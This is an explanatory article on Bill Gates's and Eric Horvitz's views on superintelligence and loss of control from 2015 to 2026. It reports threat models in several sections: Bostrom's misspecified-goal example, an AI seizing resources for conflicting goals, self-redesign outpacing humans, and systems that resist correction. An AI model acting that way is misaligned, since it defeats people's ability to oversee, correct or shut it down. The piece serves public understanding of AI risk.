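# Bill Gates and Eric Horvitz on superintelligence: the January 2015 disagreement

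## What Gates and Horvitz said in January 2015

On 28 January 2015, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered questions from Reddit users. One asked how dangerous superintelligent machines would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," Gates replied, adding that he did not understand why some people were not concerned. The same day, the BBC quoted Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft Research's main laboratory, on the prospect that people might lose control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Several outlets then reported that Gates had contradicted Microsoft's head of research, but Horvitz did not hold that post and Gates had not mentioned him.

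Gates no longer ran Microsoft. He had stepped down in 2008, as Silicon UK's *Bill Gates* noted, and was giving away billions through his foundation, though he still worked with the company on one project. Horvitz was a career AI researcher who had studied how a computer with limited time and information should make decisions, and had applied the work to medicine and traffic prediction. He had also been president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society.

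Both men were talking about future AI, not the software of 2015. Superintelligence means a machine intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off an AI system whose behaviour they do not want. An existential threat is a danger that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had tied these ideas together in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. The Fiscal Times summarized his argument that machines with roughly human abilities would soon give way to far more capable ones. People would find these later machines too hard to control, because a goal loses its nuances when someone translates it into terms a machine can follow. In Bostrom's example, a machine has the goal of making people smile. A human researcher would think of jokes, while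 a superintelligence might find it more efficient to paralyse everyone's face into a grin. The control problem is how to keep an AI acting as people intend when it is more capable than they are.

### The warnings of 2014

Elon Musk, chief executive of the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter on 3 August 2014 and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". On 24 October, he spoke at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference, where someone in the audience raised the subject. Musk guessed that AI is probably "our biggest existential threat", according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). He said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulation, perhaps international. In a widely repeated remark, he compared AI with the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. Kedmey (2014),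 in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, remarked that Musk spoke with unusual force.

The physicist Stephen Hawking followed with a warning on 2 December. He was responding to a question about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Hawking said such primitive forms had been very useful, but that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Unlike Musk, he explained how this would happen. Once people had built such a machine, it would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

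### January 2015 by date

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit that worked to reduce extreme risks from technology, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January. On 11 January, Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, announced the resulting open letter, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, shows that Horvitz, Hawking and Musk signed it. On 15 January, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Musk announced a gift of $10 million to pay for such research.

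On 21 January the journalist Steven Levy published an interview in which Gates already sided with Musk. Five days later a computing research blog reposted an essay by Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, during the society's winter meeting in Austin, Texas. In *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) judged the fear that superintelligent systems would threaten human survival to be closer to fiction than to fact.

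Horvitz's filmed interview came out the same week. He released it, along with a blog post, to mark winning AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize for AI research. The BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* gives the fullest account of the film. Horvitz acknowledged long-standing concerns that people might "lose control of certain kinds of intelligences", but said he did not think this would happen, because "we will be very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems". He thought people would eventually get "incredible benefits" in every part of life, from science to the economy.

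Horvitz based his confidence on the care that developers would take before they put a system to use. He did not say that machines would stay too weak to cause trouble, and the BBC reported that he thought AI systems could achieve consciousness, a bolder forecast than anything Gates offered that week. Another remark in the same report fits less well with his confidence in developers, because competing companies have reasons to release products early. Horvitz called AI "the next if not last enduring competitive battlefield" for the big technology companies, and expected the contest between Microsoft's Cortana, Apple's Siri and Google Now to intensify research and investment.

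Horvitz was more guarded in the blog post than in the video. He wrote that he was optimistic, but that "we'll need to remain vigilant" about risks. He worried about privacy, because a program can infer a lot about a person from small amounts of seemingly harmless data. He also worried about AI that drives cars or controls surgical robots, which would have to behave safely and in line with human goals even in situations nobody had foreseen. He expected software engineering and AI safety research to handle these problems, but said much work remained.

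### The Reddit exchange

An AMA, short for "Ask Me Anything", is a public question-and-answer session on Reddit. This was Gates's third, according to *Artificial intelligence will become strong and threaten us, says Bill Gates* (Griffin, 2015). The session was not about AI in particular, and people asked about his regrets, his foundation's machine for turning sewage into drinking water, and what he liked to spread on bread.

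Holley (2015) reports in *Bill Gates On Future Of AI* that, midway through, a user asked what personal computing would look like in 2045. Gates expected rapid progress. He predicted that within ten years computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation, and robots would be able to pick fruit or move a hospital patient. He also described the Personal Agent, the project he was working on with Microsoft. It would work across all of a person's devices, remember everything, help its owner find things again, and help choose what deserved attention. Some readers joked about Clippy, the animated paperclip that used to offer help in Microsoft Office. Another wrote, more seriously, that whoever controlled such an agent would control what information people took in.

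A user called beastcoin asked the question about superintelligence shortly afterwards. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary* printed it in full. Beastcoin asked "How much of an existential threat do you think machine superintelligence will be" and whether end-to-end encryption of all internet activity could do anything to protect people. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Beastcoin's idea was that a machine would be less dangerous if it could find out less.

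Gates ignored the second half of Beastcoin's question, the only part of the exchange about a remedy. He did not fully answer the first half either. Beastcoin had asked how much of a threat superintelligence would be, but Gates gave no probability, did not compare it with other dangers, and did not use the word "existential".

In his five-sentence reply, Gates predicted that machines would first "do a lot of jobs for us" without being superintelligent, which he thought "should be positive if we manage it well". A few decades later, he wrote, "the intelligence is strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and said he could not understand why some people were unconcerned.

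Gates didn't say when AI would become a concern, but his answer about 2045 gives a rough idea. If capable robots were about ten years off, and the trouble would come a few decades after machines were doing much of the work, then he meant around the middle of the century or later. He also didn't explain what a machine "strong enough to be a concern" would do or why people could not stop it. Readers who wanted that argument had to get it from Musk or Bostrom.

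Gates did not mention Hawking either. The Quartz headline named Hawking alongside Musk, and Griffin also wrote that Gates was joining the two men. Hawking may well have been among the "some others", since his warning was famous and eight weeks old, but the press was guessing.

Gates was cheerful about AI in the rest of the session. One user asked whether programming was still a sensible career for non-experts, given that automation would probably replace the lower-level jobs. "It is safe for now!" Gates answered, according to Design News (2015), and he said that knowing how to program would always be useful. He allowed for "a prospect for change in this area for the next generation". He also wrote that he would probably have become an AI researcher if Microsoft had not worked out. His optimism is consistent with his warning, because on his timetable the Personal Agent and the fruit-picking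 robots belonged to the first stage, which he expected to go well.

### How the press made a quarrel of it

HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* contrasted the two remarks as "Microsoft: 'AI Isn't A Threat'. Bill Gates: 'Yes It Is'", though neither man had used those words. Rawlinson (2015), writing for the BBC on 29 January, said that Gates had "contradicted" Horvitz. The Week's *Bill Gates* called Gates's view "contradictory". Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) instead presented the disagreement as one between Gates and AI researchers in general.

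Part of the contrast came from careless paraphrase. Horvitz had used "fundamentally" in predicting that people would not lose control, but Rawlinson wrote that Horvitz "fundamentally" did not see AI as a threat. The Week reported that he believed AI presented no great risks, and Trusted Reviews' *Bill Gates 'concerned' about artificial intelligence* reported that he believed over-intelligent AI is not a risk. These paraphrases made Horvitz appear to deny that AI had any risks, though he had just published a blog post about them, with a link to the video. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* quoted the essay's line about doomsday and science fiction but left out the next sentence, in which Dietterich and Horvitz say a great deal of work remains. A discussion forum post that also emphasized the line drew complaints that it had cut the passage short, and its heading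 now reads *(misleading title removed)*.

Several news outlets misstated Horvitz's job. HuffPost UK and ITPro both called him chief of Microsoft Research, and The Irish Times' *Microsoft research chief says AI 'will not end human race'*, a piece supplied by the Guardian, called him head of the company's research division. Trusted Reviews' *Microsoft* put him in charge of about 1,000 scientists and engineers. He was managing director of the laboratory in Redmond, Washington, the title that Microsoft's writer Linn (2015) gives him in *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*. Peter Lee headed Microsoft Research as a whole. The mistake may have started with the BBC (2015), which called Horvitz the chief of Microsoft Research in an early version of its story. The later version calls him "a Microsoft Research chief", which is easy to misread. The mistake helped the story because it presented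 a laboratory director's opinion as the company's, and so set Microsoft against its founder.

It is unclear whether Gates was answering Horvitz. Trusted Reviews wrote that he was "likely referencing" Horvitz's comments of the day before, but offered no evidence. The timing allows it, since the BBC's story about the video carries the date of the AMA. Gates was also working with Microsoft and could have heard of the remark. His phrase "some people" could refer to Horvitz as easily as to anyone else.

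The other evidence suggests that Gates and Horvitz were each responding to the public argument that Musk and Hawking had started, not to each other, and that journalists probably paired their replies because both men had ties to Microsoft. Gates was answering a stranger's question, and neither the question nor his reply refers to Horvitz. Holley's Washington Post report on the session doesn't mention Horvitz either. Gates had also taken the same position a week earlier in the Levy interview, where he set himself apart from the Google camp. Horvitz spoke before the AMA took place. His blog post refers to "some well-known people expressing anxieties about machine intelligence", and although HuffPost UK reported him as saying that he disagreed with Hawking, the words it quoted from him name nobody.

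## Gates's case for concern, from 2015 to 2026

Gates had given a fuller answer a week before the AMA, when Steven Levy asked him in an interview whether AI threatened society, or even humanity's survival. Gates described two threats. One was that AI would replace workers fast enough to upset working life, including the jobs that give people "a sense of purpose and worth". He did not expect this to be a dramatic problem within ten years, but thought it could be within 20 to 30. The other, longer-term threat was "so-called strong AI", a common name for machines with general intelligence at or above the human level. Gates said such an AI might control resources, "so its goals are somehow conflicting with the goals of human systems".

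That remark about resources is the closest Gates came in January 2015 to explaining how superintelligence could do harm. A machine with peculiar goals matters little if it only answers questions, but if it runs power stations or bank accounts, it can use them for something its owners never wanted, at the expense of everyone who depends on them. Gates did not say why the machine's goals would conflict with people's. Bostrom offered a reason, that goals lose their nuances in translation, and Gates was soon recommending his book.

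Gates thought both threats deserved study, but he was "certainly not in the camp" that wanted to stop AI or slow it down. He placed himself nearer to Musk and Bill Joy than to "the Google camp", which he did not define. In his 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called for a halt to research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A commenter on LessWrong found it interesting that Gates would name Joy while rejecting a halt. The simplest reading is that Gates shared Joy's worry but disagreed with him about stopping research.

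### The argument at Boao

Gates made a more detailed argument in March 2015 at the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in China, where Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed him and Musk. According to 33rd Square's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk Discuss Superintelligence and More* (2015), Gates started with the human brain. He said evolution has given people "a general purpose learning algorithm", but it runs on "an extremely slow computer" with very little memory. He added that a brain can send data to other brains only by talking, and that every new brain has to start over, without even knowing how to walk.

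Nobody had yet written software that could turn experience into knowledge the way the brain does. Once somebody did, the program would be free of the brain's handicaps, so Gates expected it to reach "the superhuman level almost as soon as that algorithm is implanted in silicon". People might not notice when it was only as clever as they were. The program would not need a long education, because it could read the internet. "We've essentially been building the content base for the superintelligence," Gates said.

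If he was right, people would not have years to study a machine of human ability before a far more capable one existed. In *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2015), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, reported Gates's impatience with anyone who dismissed the subject: "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Gates had expressed the same puzzlement on Reddit, but at Boao he gave a reason for it.

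The argument works only if human intelligence comes mainly from one learning method. If it comes instead from many specialized abilities that evolved separately, engineers might have to reproduce them one at a time, and machines would overtake people in some fields long before others. Gates also assumed the method would run quickly on the computers of the day. A program that needed a warehouse full of chips to think at a human pace would at first be no faster than a person, although engineers could improve it later and make copies.

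His point about the internet is also incomplete. Text mostly records what people already know. In mathematics, a machine can go further by checking its own proofs, but biology and engineering depend on experiments, which take time however fast the machine is. A machine could also be superhuman without being dangerous, so Gates's case for concern needed the conflict of goals he had described to Levy.

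Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did learn largely from text on the internet, so Gates was right about the content base. But they did not surpass people in every field at once. Gates recalled in *Guest essay*, an abridged version of an essay he published in August 2026, that not long ago models could not solve a simple Sudoku or count the Rs in "strawberry". Someone who still accepts the Boao argument could reply that these models never had the brain's learning method, and that the sudden jump is still to come. That reply is hard to test because nobody has a full description of the brain's method to compare with theirs.

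Gates also said at Boao that he would "highly recommend" Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He and Musk agreed on how serious the risk was, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). Musk had just compared AI with nuclear research, in which releasing the energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult. He wanted far more effort to go into making AI safe than into advancing it. Gates did not go that far, but he called the Future of Life Institute's new research programme, which Musk was funding, "absolutely fantastic". In 2015, then, Gates's remedy was more safety research, without limits on AI research itself.

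### The dates Gates implied

Gates's answers on Reddit pointed to the middle of the century or later. A second estimate combines them with his interview with Levy, in which he said that job losses could become dramatic in 20 to 30 years, or between 2035 and 2045. If the danger came "a few decades" after that, and the phrase means 20 or 30 years, it would begin between about 2055 and 2075.

This is an inference, since Gates never put the two remarks together. The estimate may also be too late, because machines could do a lot of jobs well before job losses became dramatic. Counting instead from 2025, when he expected capable robots, gives 2045 to 2055.

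The Boao argument does not fit well with either estimate, because it depends on a learning algorithm and nobody can predict when someone will discover it. If machines could pass the human level almost as soon as somebody found that algorithm, decades of useful and harmless machines would not be evidence that the danger was still far off.

### Second thoughts, 2016 to 2023

In Gates's next AMA, in 2016, a user asked whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI was an existential threat and needed regulation. He answered that he had not seen "any concrete proposal" for regulating it, but that the idea was worth discussing. His reason, which Hutt quotes in *Bill Gates on Reddit*, differed from the one he gave in 2015. He said he shared Musk and Hawking's view that danger arises "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence".

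In 2014, Hawking had warned about a machine that redesigns itself until people cannot compete with it. Gates was now describing people who own a very capable machine and gain power over everyone else. He added that the dangers concerned "power and eventually control", which could mean the owners losing control of the machine or controlling other people. The distinction matters because solving the control problem would give the owners a more reliable tool without protecting anyone from them.

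In a 2017 joint interview with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, Gates said he disagreed with Musk about the control problem, which "isn't something that people should feel is imminent," according to VentureBeat. He said people should not panic, but should not "blithely ignore" the fact that the problem could eventually emerge. Nadella was more confident, saying "Control is a choice," which is close to what Horvitz had argued in 2015.

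This remark follows from the dates Gates had implied, though it sounds like a retreat. Even on the earlier estimate, the danger was more than 25 years away in 2017. Gates had agreed with Musk that there was a problem, and he now disagreed about how soon it would arrive. The remark is harder to reconcile with what he said at Boao. If people might not notice when a machine reaches the human level, it is not obvious how Gates could know that the problem was still distant. He could have answered that nobody had found the learning algorithm yet, but that answer assumes people would recognize it when they did.

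By 2023, language models had changed Gates's mind about what AI could do. The leaders of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had shown him their technology in 2022. In *The Age of AI has Begun*, he wrote that this was one of two revolutionary demonstrations of technology he had seen in his life. The other was the graphical user interface, the system of windows and icons, which he first saw in 1980.

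That March, Musk and more than 1,100 others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Gates rejected the idea. "I don't think asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges," he told Reuters, as Pringle (2023) reported in *'It won't solve the challenges'*. He said he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should. He also told ABC News that pausing only "the good guys" would probably do harm, as Good Morning America recalled in 2026.

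In July 2023 Gates wrote that the future of AI was "not as grim as some people think or as rosy as others think". *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023) describes the precedents he relied on. Governments responded to cars with speed limits, safety standards and licences rather than a ban. The treaties and inspections that limit the spread of nuclear weapons had faults, but he thought they had prevented all-out nuclear war. He also thought a pause in AI development would favour criminals, who would keep making new tools while everyone else stopped.

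Gates had already opposed a pause when he told Levy that he did not want to slow AI down. His reassurance was new, but he did not reconcile it with his own argument of 2015. Cars and warheads have no goals, and the rules for them work by restraining the people who own them. Such rules are a good model for dealing with hackers and forgers, but a poor one for a machine that controls resources and has goals of its own. Gates could hold both views if he thought the chatbots of 2023 were still far from strong AI. He still held the older worry in May 2023, when he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

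### The alarm of 2026

In his annual letter at the start of 2026, Gates warned about two main risks, one involving bad actors and the other jobs. He did not include loss of control as a main risk. *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him as saying that a non-government group designing a biological weapon with open-source AI, which anyone can download and alter, was now a greater risk than a natural pandemic.

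He became much more insistent in the summer. On 26 August, in a nearly 6,000-word essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates (2026) declared that a "turbulent AI era" had begun. He explained his timing in an interview with The New York Times, which appears in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). He said that AI had improved far faster than he expected and that companies had ignored milestones they once said would call for more caution, such as AI escaping its creators' control or producing recipes for biological weapons. He thought they were going "full speed ahead" and hoping that AI would do more good than harm.

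His most recent shock had been Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Coding is the subject Gates knows best, so he can judge the tool at first hand, and he found it "in a meaningful sense better than I am". His claim that technology executives are "very worried" in private rests on his word alone, though he knows many of them. "I don't really know anybody who's not concerned," he said in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), whereas in 2015 he had been unable to understand the people who were unconcerned.

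In September, Gates responded to President Trump, who had called claims about serious harm from AI a "hoax". Gates said Trump was reacting as most people do at first, by assuming that AI is like past technologies, according to CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* (2026). Later that month, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and cyberattacks early in the year. He said it was "insane" to leave the industry to regulate itself, according to Constantin (2026) in *'The most dangerous thing'*. On 3 December, he predicted at an Axios summit that serious cyberattacks would make the news every week for years, as Bragg (2026) reported in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*.

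Loss of control is a small part of these concerns. In the abridged August essay, Gates spends eight paragraphs on job losses and several more on fraud, cyberattacks and weapons. One heading warns that AI will help "people (and perhaps AIs) to do more harm", but only two sentences are about harm by AIs. He writes that people will eventually not be the only ones with the power to do harm with AI, and that AI systems already sometimes act in ways their designers did not intend. The full essay is much longer and may say more, but GeekWire does not include loss of control in its list of the harms the essay describes, which ranges from job losses and engineered diseases to governments that kill without a human decision.

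Gates still counts loss of control as a danger. He told Axios that the warning lights for AI control, cybersecurity, biology and human relationships were all "flashing either yellow or red". In October, he said in Digital Journal's *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026) that the risk of AI "getting out of control" was still years away and that the immediate worry was "bad people" using existing systems without safeguards. This seems to conflict with his complaint in August that companies had ignored AI escaping its creators' control. He may have meant that AI has so far escaped control only briefly.

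"Years away" is still much sooner than the decades Gates implied in 2015. He has also raised his expectations of AI's abilities. In August, he wrote that AI would soon be substantially better than humans at "many tasks". In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, published on 4 December, he changed this to "most tasks". Such a machine would not quite be a superintelligence, since it might not surpass the best people, but in 2015 Gates expected far less this early.

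Gates's case in 2026 is easier to support than the one he made at Boao because it does not depend on a single learning algorithm, a sudden jump in capability or a machine with goals of its own. Most of what alarms him now could happen while people kept full control of their machines, since a terrorist or an employer who wants to replace staff needs only a capable system that follows instructions.

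### What Gates wants governments to do

Many of Gates's proposals concern work. An American employer pays payroll tax on a worker's wages but can usually write off the cost of a robot immediately, so the tax system favours robots over workers. Gates wants to tax robots and also AI tokens, the small units of text or other data by which companies measure and charge for AI use. The money would pay for retraining and a stronger safety net. He accepts the criticism that such a tax is not perfectly efficient, but thinks a richer society could tolerate some inefficiency to keep people employed.

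Gates would also close some work to machines and call it "Human Reserved". Some of his reasons are economic, as with a 55-year-old construction worker who could not happily retrain to care for the elderly. Others are not. He writes that a robot should not tell a patient that a disease is incurable, even though it could.

Gates wants compulsory rules for the most dangerous uses. In August, he offered to debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of AI systems that could help someone start a pandemic. He also called for an international organization that would borrow from nuclear inspections and air travel regulation.

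Gates's letter of 4 December proposed seven steps for the incoming Congress's first 100 days, which Stan (2026) lists in order in *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people*. Gates asks lawmakers to use AI in their own work and to fund trials of it in public services, because he still expects large benefits, especially in health and education. He wants one office to direct AI policy across the government, and he also asks for retraining and better tracking of job losses. The remaining steps cover safety rules for advanced models, protection for children who use AI companions, and defences against cyberattacks and biological threats. Gates argues that only the federal government could respond to unemployment on the scale he fears. Marsano (2026), in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*, reports that Gates compared the task with the work programmes of the Great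 Depression.

The safety rules are the part of the letter most directly relevant to loss of control. They would require companies to share safety evaluations with the government before releasing their most advanced models, and to report serious incidents. Gates would also ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in forms that let users remove the safeguards, according to *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority* (Fried, 2026). That ban is aimed at misuse, and a check before release would come too late if a company lost control of a model it was still testing or using only in-house.

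Gates has changed his mind most clearly about how fast AI should advance. In 2015 he did not want to slow it down, and in 2023 he asked why anyone should stop. In August 2026 he wrote that he would probably support "a credible plan for slowing down AI advances globally", though he did not expect to see one because economic and geopolitical pressures were too strong. He has doubted since 2023 that every country would agree to a slowdown, but he no longer questions its purpose. He told Congress that he had always wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, but that "with AI, my feelings are different".

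## Horvitz's case that people will keep control

Horvitz predicted that people would keep control because he expected that "we will be very proactive" in fielding AI. He gave no other reason in the remarks the BBC printed, so the prediction would lose its support if developers turned out to be careless.

Horvitz seems to have used "we" to mean AI researchers and the companies that employ them. He had spent much of the previous seven years trying to get them to think ahead.

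### The panel and the hundred-year study

In 2008, as president of AAAI, Horvitz set up a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University, and AAAI lists Dietterich as a panellist. One group studied an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design more intelligent computers, which design better ones still. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that the panellists doubted both the explosion and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems".

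The panellists still wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. Some also wanted a sharper definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could judge how likely it was. Yet before anyone had done the research, the group suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

Slow progress was part of the reason for that comfort. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman chose the site partly for that association, but they warned against taking the comparison too far. The biologists had met soon after sudden advances led to a moratorium on some of their research. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and AI researchers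 found the pace somewhat disappointing.

Horvitz decided that these questions needed more than one panel, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a century-long study with a new report every five years. In *Reflections and Framing*, Horvitz (2014) proposed 18 topics for this One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, including "Loss of control of AI systems". He asked whether a superintelligence could threaten humanity, how that could happen, and what people could do beforehand to make it less likely. He wrote that research might show the feared outcomes to be infeasible, but that "anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted".

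Horvitz also worried about moving too slowly. Hospitals were not using AI that could already save lives, and he expected such delays to matter more than the concerns people had raised about AI. He wanted the study to examine whether premature anxiety about losing control might slow or stop valuable research. He wanted developers to field more AI, but carefully. Those aims are compatible for a program that predicts which patients will fall ill, but harder to combine when a system is powerful and nobody fully understands it.

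A separate panel writes each of the study's reports, so they record how expert opinion has changed, not Horvitz's own opinion. The first, in 2016, dealt with city life in 2030, and GeekWire summarized it as advice not to worry about a robot uprising for at least 15 years. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who was surprised by the report's statement that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". In November 2026 the third panel found that AI had advanced faster than both expectations and governance, according to a summary in Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

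Horvitz's signature was third on the 2015 open letter, after Russell's and Dietterich's. The text, which AAAI's magazine printed as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), mentions the AAAI panel as an earlier effort of the same kind. The signatories agreed that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which committed nobody to a view about superintelligence. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), both signed the letter, although Yudkowsky took the danger of superintelligence far more seriously.

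### The January essay and its critics

In their January 2015 essay, Dietterich and Horvitz explained more fully what being proactive would involve. One of the three risks they named was programming errors, which matter more when software controls cars, surgical robots or weapons. They therefore wanted developers to redouble their work on software quality. Another was cyberattacks, because AI is as open to attack as any other software. Wladawsky-Berger (2017) quotes their view that people must be much more confident that AI can survive large attacks before letting it make high-stakes decisions.

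They named the remaining risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to carry water and then cannot make it stop. In their modern version, reproduced in the forum post *(misleading title removed)*, a passenger tells a self-driving car to "get us to the airport as quickly as possible!" The car might drive at 300 miles an hour and run over pedestrians. It would be following the order exactly, not rebelling, but the order left out everything that a human driver takes for granted.

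Dietterich and Horvitz also classed stories about out-of-control superintelligence as cases where people had failed to instruct the machine correctly. Bostrom's machine that paralyses faces into a grin goes wrong in this way. Dietterich and Horvitz therefore agreed with him about one way AI could fail, but were much more hopeful about preventing it.

They thought an AI system should work out what people intend, and check whether most people would consider the behaviour normal or reasonable. It should watch itself for abnormal behaviour that might come from a bug, an attack or a misunderstanding. It should know when to stop and "ask for directions", and always accept feedback. They also thought developers must not put a system in control of anything dangerous without "a high degree of assurance" that it would behave safely.

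The two men also pointed out that relying on people to step in is difficult, because people who have not been paying close attention do not fully understand the situation. Some airliners had crashed for this reason when pilots took over from the autopilot.

The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum whose members had debated superintelligence for years. Its author thought these remedies were "hopelessly beyond the current state of the art", arguing that computers lacked the common sense to judge what is reasonable and that AI systems were notoriously bad at noticing when they had "lost the plot". The author also complained that Dietterich and Horvitz had ignored how superintelligence makes the control problem harder, and that they seemed to expect only better versions of Siri and Cortana.

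Some readers replied that the author had misread the essay. One noted that the two men were listed near the top of the open letter, and thought they were telling the public that researchers knew safety was important and were working on it. The author answered that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on the control of superintelligence. A reader replied that a MIRI researcher had presented one of the institute's open problems at an AAAI workshop that Dietterich attended. Another commenter argued that superintelligence is dangerous only if it is extreme, arrives quickly and does not acquire good goals along with its intelligence, and thought the quick arrival was the most doubtful of these conditions.

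The replies are a better defence of the two men's attitude than of their remedies. The complaint about common sense is dated, because today's language models usually infer what a request like the passenger's leaves unsaid. The complaint about superintelligence still applies, because asking for directions works when the person who gives them understands the situation. If a machine is planning something that no human can follow, human approval offers little protection. Even pilots, who know how to fly, have failed to take over safely. A machine can also understand what people want without acting on it. A superintelligence might know that nobody wants a paralysed grin and still pursue the goal its makers gave it by mistake.

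### The October version

Dietterich and Horvitz dealt with superintelligence more directly in a revised essay, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in October 2015 in Communications of the ACM, a leading computing journal. They dropped the line about doomsday and science fiction, and lowered the speed of the car in their example to 125 miles an hour. They expanded their list of risks to five by adding the effect of automation on jobs and the distribution of wealth, and the difficulty of passing control between people and machines, which they had described in January but not counted as a separate risk. They urged computer scientists to keep studying loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judged the risks to be "very small and far in the future".

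This time they gave a technical reason for doubting an intelligence explosion. They thought it ran counter to what researchers understood about computational complexity, or how the work a problem takes grows with its size. For some problems, each extra item doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items. If designing better minds is such a problem, each further gain will soon become harder for a self-improving machine to achieve.

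The argument is weaker than it looks. The best-known limits of this sort apply to finding exact answers in the hardest cases, and good approximations are usually enough for both people and machines. The limits also don't establish how far above human intelligence the ceiling is. Dietterich and Horvitz acknowledged that no formal work had explored the possibility deeply, and that machines redesigning themselves might still make "significant jumps in competencies".

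Horvitz and Dietterich also warned that, without careful oversight, an autonomous system in control of large weapons, much of the world's financial markets or devices that synthesize biological molecules "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". Gates had voiced a similar fear about strong AI to Levy, but this warning applied to much weaker machines. Horvitz and Dietterich wanted more study of how superintelligence, or anything else, might cause "even temporary losses of control". If the risk proved significant, researchers would have to develop safety practices to reduce it.

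### Horvitz's later views

Horvitz sounded more dismissive in *Forget killer robots*, an interview with Junn (2017). He said long-term questions about AI were getting "way too much attention right now", and that humanity was far more likely to wipe itself out. "I see no reason why powerful intelligences would be malevolent," he said, but the car in his own essay was not malevolent either. He was more worried about propaganda, and correctly predicted that within a few years people would be able to use AI to make realistic video of politicians saying anything they wanted them to say.

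In 2016 Horvitz's employer, Microsoft, put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned from the people who talked to it. In less than 24 hours it was posting racist and sexist abuse. Horvitz told Junn that Microsoft had studied the failure carefully and had since released more successful chatbots. Microsoft could learn from the failure because Tay was easy to withdraw, but a company might not get a second attempt with a system that could resist correction.

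In May 2023 Horvitz and Gates both signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which concerns the risk of extinction. Horvitz was listed as Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, also signed. The statement gives no probability and describes no route to extinction, so Horvitz could sign it and still expect people to keep control. His signature is harder to reconcile with his 2017 interview, in which he called the preoccupation with science fiction "a huge distraction".

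Language models gave Horvitz a new reason for caution. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) wrote that the capabilities of neural networks, the type of program behind chatbots, were "emerging faster than our understanding of their underlying principles". In 2015 he had wanted a high degree of assurance before anyone put AI in control of dangerous systems, and that assurance is hard to get for a program whose workings nobody understands. In *Now, Later, and Lasting*, Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) put research on the capabilities and limits of AI first among ten recommendations. They considered both the short-term and long-term effects of AI critically important.

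His optimism has remained conditional. In an October 2025 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he argued that AI could help people live healthier lives if they made the right choices, according to The Tech's *Microsoft Chief Science Officer Dr. Eric Horvitz discusses the promises and perils* (2025). He expected that in 50 years today's transformers, the design behind language models, would look as primitive as a Franklin stove, an eighteenth-century iron heater.

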